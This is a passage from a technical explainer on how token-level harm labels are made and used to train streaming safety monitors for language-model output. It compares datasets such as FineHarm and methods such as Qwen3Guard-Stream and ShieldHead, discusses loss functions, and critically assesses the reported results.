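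The rule for partial overlaps matters because many tokenizers attach the space before a word to the word's first token. For example, a tokenizer might split "sucked" into " suck", at characters 9 to 13, and "ed", at 14 and 15. If the annotator highlights only the word, at characters 10 to 15, a rule that requires the whole token to lie inside the span would label "ed" harmful and " suck" harmless. Labelling every token that overlaps the span avoids this, but if the highlight runs one space too far, the next word's first token is also labelled harmful.

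Such slips are fairly common. *HLE-UPC at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021), another competition entry, found that about 90% of the toxic spans matched word boundaries exactly. The rest included stray spaces, single letters and words with the first letter missing. The team trimmed the spaces, deleted the single letters and extended each remaining span leftwards to the start of its word. They also tried discarding partly marked words, but this worked less well.

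Another problem, which cleaning can't solve, is that the first token of a harmful word often looks harmless. If a tokenizer splits "overdose" into "over" and "dose", both tokens get a harmful label, but after "over" the word could still become "overnight". "Double" in "double the dose" is ambiguous in the same way. A gate that sees only the prefix has to guess what comes next to match a removal label at the start of a span, so removal labels require some forecasting too.

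### HiddenGuard's spans

Mei and colleagues made the removal labels for HiddenGuard, which redacts single tokens, from harmful text that uncensored models had written for an earlier safety project. GPT-4o proposed the harmful segments, and a second stage refined these into tags marking each character as at the beginning of, inside or outside a harmful span. The researchers then converted the tags into token labels. The dataset has 4,993 entries, 3,994 for training and 999 for testing.

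The researchers took harmless text from ordinary conversations, examples designed to expose exaggerated refusals, and the preferred answers in an Anthropic dataset. They sampled 3,994 training entries from these sources to match the number of harmful ones. Half of the training entries therefore contain harmful spans, a far higher share than would appear on most services, and the rest should contain none.

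Because the spans are stored as characters, the same annotations can be converted for any generator's vocabulary. Mei and colleagues tested HiddenGuard on three generators, so this presumably saved them from labelling the text three times.

The labels' accuracy is unknown, which is their main weakness. Mei and colleagues don't say whether people or a model did the refining, and they report no agreement figure for the spans. If GPT-4o missed a harmful passage and the refinement didn't add it, the passage is labelled harmless in the test set, and a gate that catches it scores worse. The paper describes human judgement only for scoring, where volunteers agreed that redacting 90% of a harmful sequence was enough to neutralise it. The remaining 10% could in principle include the one word that makes the sequence harmful.

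### FineHarm's nouns, verbs and adjectives

FineHarm, the dataset behind the Streaming Content Monitor, has about 29,000 prompt-response pairs and no human token labels. Li and colleagues began with 8,338 harmful and 29,564 benign responses from the existing WildGuard dataset. They generated more harmful responses with an uncensored Llama model and labelled the new ones by a majority vote of three automatic moderation tools. This brought the total to 14,064 harmful responses.

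A language model then split each response into sentences and labelled every sentence. The researchers kept a harmful response only if it had at least one harmful sentence, and a benign response only if it had none. Within harmful sentences, they labelled nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and all other words as harmless, because they observed that harmful intent shows more in content words than in prepositions and conjunctions. They labelled every word in a benign sentence as harmless. They gave each token the label of its word.

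After the sentence check, FineHarm contained 12,837 harmful and 16,245 benign responses, about 9% and 45% fewer than before. The check is the only filter that Li and colleagues describe. They prompted the labelling model to mark "harmful or sensitive" sentences, which probably explains why so many benign responses failed. A benign response about preventing overdoses, for example, could easily contain a sensitive sentence. Responses like this are the ones a gate is most likely to flag by mistake, and many of them are missing from both FineHarm's training and test data.

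| Harmful responses | Number | Sentences | Harmful sentences | Words | Harmful words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To harmful prompts | 12,677 | 267,249 | 46.0% | 5,270,193 | 32.8% |
| To other prompts | 160 | 2,934 | 40.0% | 64,437 | 27.1% |

Harmful responses to harmful prompts average 416 words, of which about 136 are labelled harmful. If harmful sentences are about as long as the others, roughly seven in ten of the words in them are labelled harmful. Li and colleagues point out that most words even in harmful responses are labelled harmless, which supports their case for fine-grained labels. But 136 words is still much more than an editor would usually need to cut.

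Before settling on parts of speech, Li and colleagues tried three other ways to label tokens. The simplest gave every token the label of the whole response. Another ran each harmful response through two versions of a model, one with safety training and one without, and marked tokens whose likelihood differed by at least 0.5 between them. The last asked GPT-4o-mini to make the response harmless by deleting words, and marked the deleted words as harmful. The researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter monitor on each kind of label and measured how well it classified whole responses:

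| Token labels | Precision, harmful responses | Recall, harmful responses | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label of the whole response | 93.1% | 96.8% | 95.4% |
| Likelihood differences | 81.8% | 99.2% | 89.9% |
| Deletions by a model | 92.8% | 91.0% | 92.8% |
| Parts of speech | 97.4% | 98.0% | 97.9% |

Li and colleagues conclude that part-of-speech labels are the most reliable, but their comparison supports only the narrower claim that these labels train the best monitor for deciding whether a response is harmful. They had no human token labels to compare with, so they didn't test whether the labels were on the right words. The test seems to depend little on location, since the second-best method simply labelled every token of a harmful response as harmful and still beat both methods that tried to find the harmful words. The researchers also inspected the three rejected kinds of label by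 hand and found none of them acceptable, but they don't report how often each was wrong.

The prompt may also have put the deletion method at a disadvantage. It gives GPT-4o-mini worked examples, two of which delete harmless words. One removes "request" from a polite refusal. Another removes "regardless of" from a sentence about respecting people whatever their beliefs, which only makes the sentence ungrammatical. A model that followed these examples would mark harmless words as harmful, so a better prompt might have improved the result.

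A more basic problem is that the likelihood method may detect where a safer model would have refused, which is closer to forecasting harmful text than to labeling the tokens to remove. A safety-trained model assigns a low probability to any sign that it is about to comply, so the two versions may differ greatly at an opening like "Sure, here are the steps" and then agree on most of the dangerous details that follow.

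### Finding where a response turns unsafe

The Qwen Team took a different approach for Qwen3Guard-Stream. Instead of judging each token separately, it looked for the one point at which a response becomes unsafe. It started from whole responses that already had a label of unsafe or controversial and processed each one as follows:

1. Cut the response after token $i$ to get a prefix.
2. Have several different language models continue the prefix, which gives $k$ complete responses.
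3. Judge each complete response with the team's generative guard. The prefix fails this test if the guard calls at least 85% of the responses unsafe or controversial.
4. Ask a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, whether the prefix is unsafe as it stands, with instructions not to guess what comes next.
5. Find the first token at which the prefix fails both tests. That token and all later ones get the label of the whole response, and all earlier ones count as safe.

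The painkiller sentence can illustrate this, with invented results for 20 continuations per prefix. After "early," perhaps 6 of the 20 continuations are unsafe, so the prefix passes. After "double", 18 are unsafe, so the prefix fails the continuation test, but the judge is given only "If the pain returns early, double" and rates it safe. At "dose" the prefix fails both tests, so "dose and drink some water" is labeled unsafe.

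The continuation test forecasts whether the full response will be harmful, while the judge labels the prefix itself. The team added the judge because a language model can drift from a harmless beginning into harmful text, which makes the continuation test label a harmless token as harmful. The continuations should also correct the judge's mistakes. If a prefix ends in "how to overdose" and the passage is about prevention, the judge may label it unsafe, but most continuations should turn out safe. When a prefix does contain harm, nearly every continuation will fail the test, because the complete response includes the prefix. The final label is therefore essentially a prefix label, with the continuations as a safeguard against the judge flagging a prefix too early.

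The procedure needs no human token labels, but it takes a lot of computation. With ten continuations per prefix, a 500-token response could require 5,000 continuations and as many guard verdicts. The team chose the 85% threshold because it aligned well with human safety annotations in pilot experiments, but doesn't report how well or how many continuations it used. Errors in the whole-response labels also carry over to the token labels, so one wrong verdict on a response can mislabel hundreds of tokens. Qwen models produced many of the whole-response labels by voting, which reached an F1 above 0.9 against a human-labelled sample.

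Labels that never return to safe work for stopping a response, but not for redacting parts of it. One FineHarm response answers four requests: to sort some numbers, write a poem about the ocean, explain how to break into someone's email, and give a breakfast recipe. The Qwen procedure would label the recipe unsafe because it comes after the hacking instructions. FineHarm labels each sentence separately, so the recipe can be labeled safe.

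*SentGuard*, which works at the sentence level, uses the same one-way rule to check its data. Once a prefix of a response is labelled unsafe, no later prefix may be labelled safe unless the developers correct the earlier label. They also inspected a subset by hand to confirm that the labels correctly identified the first unsafe sentence. The rule is hard to apply when a later sentence counters an earlier one, as in "Some people double the dose. This is dangerous." An annotator who marks the first sentence unsafe must either keep that label after the warning or change it. For a gate that stops responses, changing the label seems right, since otherwise the gate would learn to cut off the warning.

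### Errors that come from the labelling rules

Some label errors are random, but others come from the labeling method and recur throughout a dataset. FineHarm's rule would mark six of the twelve words in the painkiller sentence ("pain", "returns", "double", "dose", "drink" and "water"), but only two of them contribute to the harm. The label on "pain" is especially hard to learn because the gate has to flag it after reading only "If the pain", which could appear in any medicine leaflet. The gate can match such labels only by relying on the prompt or earlier sentences, so it partly learns to predict harm that hasn't been written yet.

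These extra labels do limited damage to a gate that stops after several flagged tokens. They raise the count inside sentences that are harmful anyway, though they may also end the response a few words too soon. But they would ruin redaction, because the reader would see "If the", two markers, "early", and then more markers with "the", "and" and "some" between them.

The rule also misses harm that depends on a function word. In "Do not call an ambulance", the harmful word is "not", because deleting it turns the sentence into good advice. FineHarm would label "call" and "ambulance" harmful and "not" harmless, because "not" isn't a noun, verb or adjective. A model that deletes as few words as possible should label this sentence correctly, even though the deletion method did worse overall. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may miss such semantic and pragmatic factors.

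Sometimes a text is harmful even though no single word or phrase in it is. Suppose a response reads, "Take two paracetamol tablets. Have a sachet of cold remedy as well." Each sentence is ordinary advice, but many cold remedies also contain paracetamol, so together they can lead to an overdose. Deleting either sentence would fix this, so two careful annotators could mark different sentences and both be right, although kappa would count this as disagreement. The prefix label is unambiguous because the text becomes harmful at "remedy". A streaming gate has already shown the first sentence by then, so labels for redaction should probably mark the second.

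Repetition causes the opposite problem. If a response contains "Double the dose. Yes, take twice as much", deleting any one word leaves the other instruction intact, so the formula above gives every token a contribution of zero, although a redacting gate has to remove both instructions.

Human annotators often had no good way to mark harm that is spread across a text. In the SemEval data, 6.1% of the toxic comments have no marked span, as do 1.8% in HateXplain. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* calls this implicit toxicity. The annotators for *Something Just Like TRuST* marked either individual words or the entire sentence. FineHarm's sentence check discards a harmful response if the labelling model finds no harmful sentence in it. The 1,227 discarded responses therefore probably include some that are harmful only when their sentences are read together, and these are missing from the data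 used to train a gate on FineHarm.

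## How is a gate trained from token labels?

Training adjusts a gate's weights in many small steps to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the gate's scores disagree with the labels. The usual loss for a token with label $y_t$ (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and score $p_t$ is binary cross-entropy:

$\ell_t = -y_t \log p_t - (1 - y_t)\log(1 - p_t)$

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for any token. If "double" is labelled harmful, the loss is 0.11 for a score of 0.9, 1.20 for a score of 0.3 and 4.61 for a score of 0.01. For a harmless token with a score of 0.1, the loss is also 0.11. The training loss is typically the average over the tokens in a batch of responses. A causal model scores every position in one pass, so a 400-token response supplies 400 training examples, but these carry much less information than 400 independent examples because neighbouring tokens share much of their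 context.

### Rare harmful tokens

Harmless tokens can dominate this average even when the gate already handles them well. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 tokens in a batch are harmful. The gate gives each harmless token a score of 0.1, which is appropriately low, and each harmful token a score of 0.3, which is too low. The table compares the total loss under ordinary cross-entropy and two common alternatives.

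| Loss | From 990 harmless tokens | From 10 harmful tokens | Harmful tokens' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 104.3 | 12.0 | 10% |
| Cross-entropy, harmful tokens weighted 99 times | 104.3 | 1,192 | 92% |
| Focal loss, focusing parameter 2 | 1.0 | 5.9 | 85% |

Weighting the rare class more heavily is the simplest remedy, but it changes what the scores mean. If a fraction $r$ of the tokens in some context are harmful and harmful tokens have weight $w$, the score that minimises the loss is $wr/(wr + 1 - r)$ instead of $r$. With a weight of 99, a token with a 5% chance of being harmful should get a score of 0.84. A score above 0.5 no longer means that a token is more likely harmful than not, so developers need to choose the threshold on separate data after training.

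Focal loss instead reduces the weight of tokens that the gate already gets right. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, introduced it for finding objects in images, where a detector may check 100,000 locations and find objects at only a few. Let $q_t$ be the probability that the gate assigns to the correct label, so $q_t = p_t$ for a harmful token and $1 - p_t$ for a harmless one. The loss is

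$\text{FL}_t = -(1 - q_t)^\gamma \log q_t$

where $\gamma$ is the focusing parameter. Setting it to 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy, and 2 worked best in their experiments. With $\gamma = 2$, a harmful token scored 0.9 contributes 0.1² × 0.105, or about 0.001, and one scored 0.3 contributes 0.7² × 1.204, or about 0.59. The second token therefore counts 560 times as much as the first, compared with 11 times under cross-entropy.

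Lin and colleagues combined focal loss with class weights, which improved accuracy slightly. They also set the detector's initial probability for the rare class to about 0.01, because otherwise errors on the common class can make early training unstable. In a linear probe, this means starting the constant $b$ at about −4.6.

Focal loss is risky when labels are noisy. Lin and colleagues note that it does the opposite of a robust loss, which reduces the influence of examples with large errors. Suppose a labelling rule wrongly marks "pain" as harmful in "If the pain returns early", and the gate correctly gives it a low score of 0.05. Under cross-entropy, the mislabelled token adds about 28 times as much to the loss as a harmful token that the gate scores at 0.9. Under focal loss with $\gamma = 2$, it adds about 2,600 times as much. For labels as rough as FineHarm's, cross-entropy seems the safer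 choice.

The label imbalance also needs less correction in FineHarm, whose word counts imply that about 20% of its words have harmful labels. Li and colleagues trained their monitor on it with standard binary cross-entropy. The imbalance is greater in deployment, where most responses contain no harm, but there it mainly affects the choice of threshold.

### The gap between training and use

A classifier trained on complete responses receives one label per response, and its loss depends only on the score at the end. A causal model can still produce a score at token 50, but the classifier was never trained to score unfinished text.

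Li, Wu and colleagues, who built the Kelp gate, write that the classifier learns as a result to rely on cues near the end of a response, so it tends to trigger late. They add that its earlier scores can fluctuate, which causes false alarms if a single flagged token is enough to stop the response.

*Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) compares two versions of a gate, ToRA, that differ only in their training labels. ToRA adds small trainable matrices to the upper half of a 0.6-billion-parameter generator. At each step, these matrices produce a second set of hidden states for a safety classifier without changing the generator's own output. One version was trained only on labels at the end of each text, while the other also had labels at 128 randomly chosen positions in each response. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of safe validation responses, the first version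 detected 19.9% of unsafe responses during streaming and the second detected 83.5%. Both had an F1 of about 81.5 on complete responses, so testing only on complete responses would have shown almost no difference between them.

The extra labels came from a teacher, the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream model. In each unsafe response, the researchers located the first two consecutive tokens that the teacher classified as unsafe or controversial. They labelled positions before this point 0 and positions from there on 1, so these are prefix labels. In the 11.6% of unsafe responses with no such point, they labelled the sampled positions 0 and kept the unsafe label at the end. They used class-weighted cross-entropy and gave the 128 intermediate labels together the same weight as the final one, so that the streaming task wouldn't overwhelm the task of judging complete responses.

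Accurate onsets seem to help mostly by letting the gate raise alarms sooner. In a pilot without the teacher's onsets, ToRA still detected 85.0% of unsafe responses, but the median alarm came 25 tokens after the harm began, compared with 5 tokens for the finished gate. The researchers ran the pilot only once. The 5% limit on false alarms didn't carry over to the BeaverTails dataset, where the finished gate flagged 8.3% of safe responses.

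The same gap can appear as missed harm or as false alarms, depending on the threshold. ToRA's version without intermediate labels missed harm because the researchers had capped its false alarms. Li and colleagues' full-detection classifiers raised more false alarms instead. Their 7-billion-parameter classifier wrongly flagged 6.7% of benign responses when it classified complete text and 36.8% when it classified growing prefixes.

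### The Streaming Content Monitor

Li and colleagues designed the Streaming Content Monitor to close this gap. It has three parts, one of which exists only during training:

- The feature extractor is a Qwen2.5 language model with 0.5, 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and no next-token head. It reads the prompt and the response and computes a hidden state $h_i$ for each response token.
- The token scorer is a linear layer that turns each $h_i$ into a probability of harm, $c_i$. During training it uses dropout, which randomly zeroes some values to reduce overfitting.
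- The response scorer is another linear layer. It reads only the last token's state, $h_n$, and computes $c_{\text{hol}}$, the probability that the whole response is harmful.

Training updates all the weights, including those of the language model, in one pass over the data. Developers then remove the response scorer because it needs the state of the last token, which the generator hasn't written yet when the monitor runs. The monitor keeps the feature extractor and the token scorer, which ends a response after a set number of flagged tokens.

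The response scorer still influences the finished monitor because training it helped shape the weights of the shared feature extractor. Li and colleagues hope that this makes the token scores reflect how responses are likely to continue. The token scores depend only on the prefix, but training with the response scorer may lead the model to encode early signs of a harmful response, such as a hint that the generator is about to comply with a dangerous request.

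The loss combines three terms:

$L = \alpha L_{\text{tok}} + (1 - \alpha)L_{\text{hol}} + \beta L_{\text{logic}}$

$L_{\text{tok}}$ is binary cross-entropy on the token labels, and $L_{\text{hol}}$ is binary cross-entropy on the response label. $L_{\text{logic}}$ is a consistency term that compares the monitor's two kinds of prediction without using any labels. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance among the three terms.

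### What the consistency term rewards

The consistency term starts from a logical rule: if the response is harmful, then at least one of its tokens is harmful. Li and colleagues represent "at least one token" by the highest token score, $c_{\text{tok}} = \max_i c_i$. The rule fails only if the response is harmful and no token is. If we treat the two predictions as independent, the probability of that is $c_{\text{hol}}(1 - c_{\text{tok}})$. The probability that the rule holds is therefore

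$1 - c_{\text{hol}}(1 - c_{\text{tok}}) = 1 - c_{\text{hol}} + c_{\text{hol}}c_{\text{tok}}$

and the loss is its negative logarithm:

$L_{\text{logic}} = -\log(1 - c_{\text{hol}} + c_{\text{hol}}c_{\text{tok}})$

| Response score $c_{\text{hol}}$ | Highest token score $c_{\text{tok}}$ | Probability that the rule holds | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 1.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
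| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

In the first two rows, the loss works as intended. It is high when the monitor classifies a response as harmful but flags no token in it, and flagging a token removes most of the loss. Li and colleagues also state that every token in a benign response should be classified as benign, but the formula doesn't include this rule. In the last two rows, where the monitor classifies the response as benign, the loss is lower when the highest token score is 0.9 (0.01) than when it is 0.2 (0.08).

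The consistency term never pushes a token score down, because raising $c_{\text{tok}}$ reduces its loss whatever the response score. A second term, $-\log(1 - c_{\text{tok}} + c_{\text{hol}}c_{\text{tok}})$, would enforce the missing rule and give a loss of 1.66 for the case in the last row. Without it, only the token labels discourage false alarms. Their effect is weak for an isolated error, because a harmless token scored 0.9 adds 2.30 to the summed loss but less than 0.01 to the average over a 400-token response.

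When Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0, which removes the token labels from the loss, the monitor performed relatively poorly and raised frequent false alarms. They attribute this to relying only on response-level information. A more specific explanation may be that the token scorer then learns only from the consistency term, which rewards high scores and never penalises them. Values of $\alpha$ between about 0.2 and 0.6 worked much better.

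The maximum also fits poorly with the monitor's stopping rule. In the main experiments, the monitor had to flag four tokens before it ended a response, but one high-scoring token can satisfy the consistency term. Averaging the four highest scores would match the stopping rule more closely.

### How well the monitor performs

The table gives macro F1 for whole responses in FineHarm's test set. The first two columns show ordinary classifiers trained on complete responses.

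| Parameters | Classifier, complete responses | Same kind of classifier, growing prefixes | Monitor without consistency term | Full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 95.74 | 88.77 | 94.78 | 95.64 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.19 | 87.79 | 92.53 | 97.91 |
| 7 billion | 92.75 | 78.60 | 96.13 | 97.45 |

At all three sizes, the full monitor scores close to or above the classifier that sees the complete response. The largest gain over the classifier on partial text is at 7 billion parameters, where macro F1 rises from 78.60 to 97.45. But this comparison probably overstates the benefit of token labels. The 7-billion-parameter classifier scored lower than the 0.5-billion-parameter one even on complete responses, which suggests its training went badly.

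The limited range of trigger settings may also have hurt the ordinary classifiers' results. Li and colleagues tried score thresholds up to 0.9 and required up to ten flagged tokens, then kept the best combination for each model. The two larger classifiers did best at the strictest setting, a threshold of 0.9 and ten tokens, so an even stricter one might have removed more of their false alarms. The monitors did best well inside the range, at four tokens and thresholds of 0.6 or 0.7.

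Most of the improvement doesn't depend on the consistency term. At 7 billion parameters, the monitor already reaches 96.13 without it. At 0.5 and 7 billion, adding the term raises recall on harmful responses by about five points and lowers precision by two to three, as expected from a term that only pushes scores up. At 1.5 billion, macro F1 rises from 92.53 to 97.91, and precision and recall both improve by about six points. The formula doesn't explain the improvement in precision. Without the term, the 1.5-billion-parameter monitor is also worse than the 0.5-billion one, so that training run may have been unlucky. Li and colleagues give only one result per configuration, so we can't tell.

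All these results share a weakness in the test data. Li and colleagues built FineHarm with one labelling pipeline, then split it 8:1:1 into training, validation and test sets. A monitor therefore scores higher on the test set if it learns the pipeline's labelling patterns, including any mistakes in its response labels.

*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter monitor on other data. Its F1 on harmful responses averaged 74.5 over three benchmarks (59.8 on SafeRLHF, 83.4 on BeaverTails and 80.4 on Aegis 2.0), compared with 97.2 on FineHarm. Much of the drop reflects harder benchmarks with different definitions of harm, since the Qwen3Guard-Stream models averaged only 74.6 to 77.0. Still, despite its high FineHarm score, the monitor did only about as well as a Qwen guard less than a tenth its size.

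Fang and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, argue that token labels make gates overfit to keywords. The monitor's behaviour partly supports this claim. Li and colleagues found that it stops responses mainly at verbs and nouns, as one would expect from labels that mark only nouns, verbs and adjectives. They also found signs that it uses context. In a response that first condemns poaching and then continues "However, for those who are determined", the monitor reacts to "However". FineHarm never labels conjunctions or adverbs as harmful, so the monitor must have learned this cue indirectly.

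### Using the scores to train a generator

A monitor's token scores can also help to train a generator. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is a method for training a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen as better and one rejected. For a response $y$ to prompt $x$, it computes

$\phi(x, y) = \gamma \log \dfrac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy from before training, and $\gamma$ is a scaling constant unrelated to the one in focal loss. The loss is $-\log\sigma(\phi(x, y^c) - \phi(x, y^r))$, with the same $\sigma$ as in a linear probe. It falls as the chosen response $y^c$ becomes more likely and the rejected response $y^r$ less likely.

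Ordinary DPO penalises every token of the rejected response, including the harmless ones. Li and colleagues replaced the rejected response's term with a weighted sum:

$\phi_s(x, y^r) = \gamma \sum_t s_t \log \dfrac{\pi_\theta(y^r_t \mid x, y^r_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^r_t \mid x, y^r_{<t})}$

Here $s_t$ is the 7-billion-parameter monitor's score for token $t$. If the rejected response is the painkiller advice, training should mainly reduce the probability of "double" and "dose" and leave the probability of "take one tablet with food" largely unchanged.

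They tested this on an uncensored Llama model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 rated how harmless its responses were, from 1 to 10, in eight categories:

| Category | Before training | DPO | DPO with token scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 5.29 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Pornographic | 3.33 | 4.11 | 5.11 |
| Crime | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Privacy | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Emotional harm | 2.30 | 2.60 | 7.20 |
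| Physical harm | 3.90 | 5.70 | 3.90 |
| Insult | 7.50 | 6.50 | 7.60 |
| Immoral | 1.10 | 1.30 | 1.90 |

The unweighted average of the eight scores is 3.5 for DPO and 4.2 with token scores, but about 80% of the net gain comes from emotional harm. On physical harm, the token scores cancelled all of DPO's improvement. Helpfulness fell slightly, from 5.61 to 5.42 on MT-Bench. Most of the harmlessness averages are exact tenths, which suggests that each category had only about ten prompts, so a few unusual answers could change any of these averages considerably.

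Besides the token weights, Li and colleagues changed the scaling constant, using 0.1 for ordinary DPO and 0.05 for the token version. A smaller constant lets the model move further from its starting point, which could by itself change how harmless the responses are. They call this application preliminary, and the results don't justify a stronger claim.

### ShieldHead and correcting labels during training

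FineHarm fixes its token labels before training, whereas *ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) starts with cruder labels and revises them as the gate learns. ShieldHead is a small neural network, with three layers by default, that reads the last-layer hidden state of a frozen generator and classifies each token as safe or unsafe. The researchers trained it on 37,976 prompt-response pairs from WildGuard, 22% of which have an unsafe response. Each token starts with the label of its whole prompt or response, which the researchers call a sentence label.

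This initially labels "the" in "double the dose" as unsafe, along with all the harmless advice around it. To correct such labels, ShieldHead keeps a prototype for each class, a vector that represents a typical hidden state of a safe or unsafe token. Each training step works as follows:

1. The head scores the tokens in the batch. For each class $c$, the method selects the tokens that the head assigns to that class most confidently.
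2. Each selected token's hidden state $h$ moves the prototype slightly towards it: $P_c \leftarrow \text{Normalize}(\gamma P_c + (1 - \gamma)h)$.
3. The method compares every token with both prototypes and turns the similarities into two probabilities, $s = \text{softmax}(P \cdot h)$.
4. It mixes these into the token's current label: $Y \leftarrow \sigma Y + (1 - \sigma)s$.
5. The head then trains on the new labels with cross-entropy.

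Here $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ are mixing constants between 0 and 1. Both start high, at 0.99 and 0.98, because the head's early predictions are unreliable, and fall to 0.95 and 0.5 during training. For the first 2,000 steps, only the prototypes change and the labels stay fixed. The full loss is $L_{\text{prompt}} + L_{\text{res}} + \lambda L_{\text{token}}$. The first two terms apply to the last token of the prompt and of the response, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the token labels.

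If the prototypes give "the" a 0.1 probability of being unsafe and $\sigma$ is 0.5, the token's unsafe label drops from 1 to 0.55 after one update, to 0.33 after two and to 0.21 after three. Conversely, a token in a safe response can gain a partly unsafe label. The Streaming Content Monitor is trained on the assumption that harmful tokens occur only in harmful responses, which rules this out.

It's unclear how much the method corrects labels. Xuan and colleagues report training for one epoch, a single pass over the data in which each response would normally appear once. Each label would then get at most one update. Because $\sigma$ never goes below 0.5, one update can't move a label past the halfway point, so the method would soften wrong labels without reversing them. With the reported batch size of eight, the 2,000 steps without label changes would also take up almost half of training.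 But the paper describes both constants as changing over several epochs, so one of the two descriptions may be wrong.

The correction does seem to help. The table shows average F1 on three prompt benchmarks and two response benchmarks, with Llama-3.1-8B as the generator:

| Training labels | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence labels only | 76.7 | 80.0 |
| Token labels only | 73.7 | 77.6 |
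| Both, without correction | 75.8 | 79.7 |
| Both, with correction | 78.1 | 81.7 |

Adding corrected token labels improves the head modestly over using none, while uncorrected ones make it slightly worse. Increasing the head from three layers to five raises the averages further, to 81.1 and 83.7, which is a larger gain than the correction provides. Another table in the paper lists the finished head's average on responses as 79.7 instead of 81.7. This is probably a copying error, because the same value of 76.7 appears under different benchmarks in the two tables, but the 2.0-point discrepancy is as large as the gain from correction on responses.

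With Gemma2-9B as the generator, ShieldHead averages 84.3 on responses, compared with 84.1 for WildGuard, a separate 7-billion-parameter guard trained on the same dataset. Xuan and colleagues conclude that a generator's hidden states already contain enough information to recognise harm. Zibakhsh and colleagues found that changing the states gave a clearer advantage. A small network trained on the frozen states of a 0.6-billion-parameter generator reached an F1 of 72.5 on complete responses, while ToRA, which adapts the upper layers, reached 81.5 with the same data and labels. Such a small generator may encode less about harm than the models that ShieldHead used, the smallest of which had 2 billion parameters.

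Xuan and colleagues also tested predictions for individual tokens, which Li and colleagues did not. Two annotators labelled 2,694 tokens in 30 prompt-response pairs and settled disagreements by discussion. ShieldHead reached an F1 of 84.7% and an accuracy of 78.0%. But 1,745 of the tokens were unsafe, so flagging every token would give an F1 of 78.6%. GPT-4, which the researchers tested on words instead of tokens, scored 73.6%.

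A head that learned the corrected labels perfectly would lose points on the token test. The annotators marked every token after the first unsafe one in a sentence as unsafe, while the correction is meant to relabel words like "the" as safe. The reported F1 and accuracy imply that ShieldHead caught about 94% of the unsafe tokens but also flagged about half of the 949 safe ones, which a gate that redacts flagged tokens would remove.

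## Can a gate learn without token labels?

Token labels are expensive to make by hand, and automatic ones are rough. FineHarm's rule, for example, marks "pain" as harmful and fails to mark "not". A response label takes only one judgement, and public datasets already contain many of them. But it doesn't mark where the harm is, so a gate trained on it has to learn that "double the dose" is the harmful part, not "take one tablet with food".

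Fang and colleagues, who built a gate called NExT-Guard, object that token labels are subjective, because a token's harmfulness often depends on distant context, and that every change of policy requires relabelling and retraining. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ADTGuard*, object to the easiest alternative, copying the response label onto every token, because it marks the harmless opening of a harmful response as unsafe.

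Researchers disagree over whether a labelling pipeline should locate the harm in a response before training or the gate should learn to locate it during training. Fang and colleagues describe Kelp and Qwen3Guard-Stream as trained on token annotations, but Li, Wu and colleagues write that they had only response labels for Kelp, and the labelling method in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* also starts from whole responses. Nobody trained Kelp, Qwen3Guard-Stream or the Streaming Content Monitor on tokens that people had marked.

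### Pooling the token scores

Learning from response labels alone is a case of multiple instance learning, in which only a group of items has a label and the items in it don't. The gate gives each token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, a pooling function combines these into one score $Z$, and the loss compares $\sigma(Z)$ with the response label. Three common pooling functions are:

- maximum: $Z = \max_i z_i$
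- mean: $Z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_i$
- softmax-weighted average: $Z = \sum_i w_i z_i$, with $w_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$

Training then changes each token's score according to the gradient of the loss, which measures how much a small change in that score would change the loss. For a harmful response under cross-entropy, the upward push on token $i$'s score is $(1 - \sigma(Z))\,\partial Z/\partial z_i$.

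Suppose the response is "Double the dose tonight", its label is harmful, and a half-trained gate gives the four tokens the scores below.

| Token | Score $z_i$ | Push, maximum | Push, mean | Push, softmax-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.018 |
| the | −2 | 0 | 0.125 | −0.006 |
| dose | 2 | 0.119 | 0.125 | 0.167 |
| tonight | −1 | 0 | 0.125 | −0.009 |

Under the maximum, training raises only the score for "dose". Under the mean, it raises all four tokens' scores equally, including those for "the" and "tonight". Under the softmax-weighted average, it raises the score for "dose" a lot and the score for "double" slightly. It lowers the other two because raising a very low score gives that token more weight, which lowers the average.

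The gate learns which tokens are harmful from differences between responses, without token labels. Training pushes token scores up in harmful responses and down in harmless ones, using the same weights for every token. "The" appears in both kinds of response, so the pushes on it roughly cancel over many responses, while those on "double the dose" are mostly upward. A word that happens to appear mainly in harmful responses will also get a high score, even if the word itself is harmless.

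A gate trained on the maximum token score learns slowly and can settle on the wrong token early. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a paper on scoring the steps of a model's reasoning, warns that giving all the credit to one item can make training unstable. *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) points out that this problem matters less in sequence models, where the network can carry the correction from one step back to earlier ones. That helps a gate whose language model is also being trained. A linear probe on frozen hidden states can't pass the correction back, so when trained on the maximum it learns from only one token per response.

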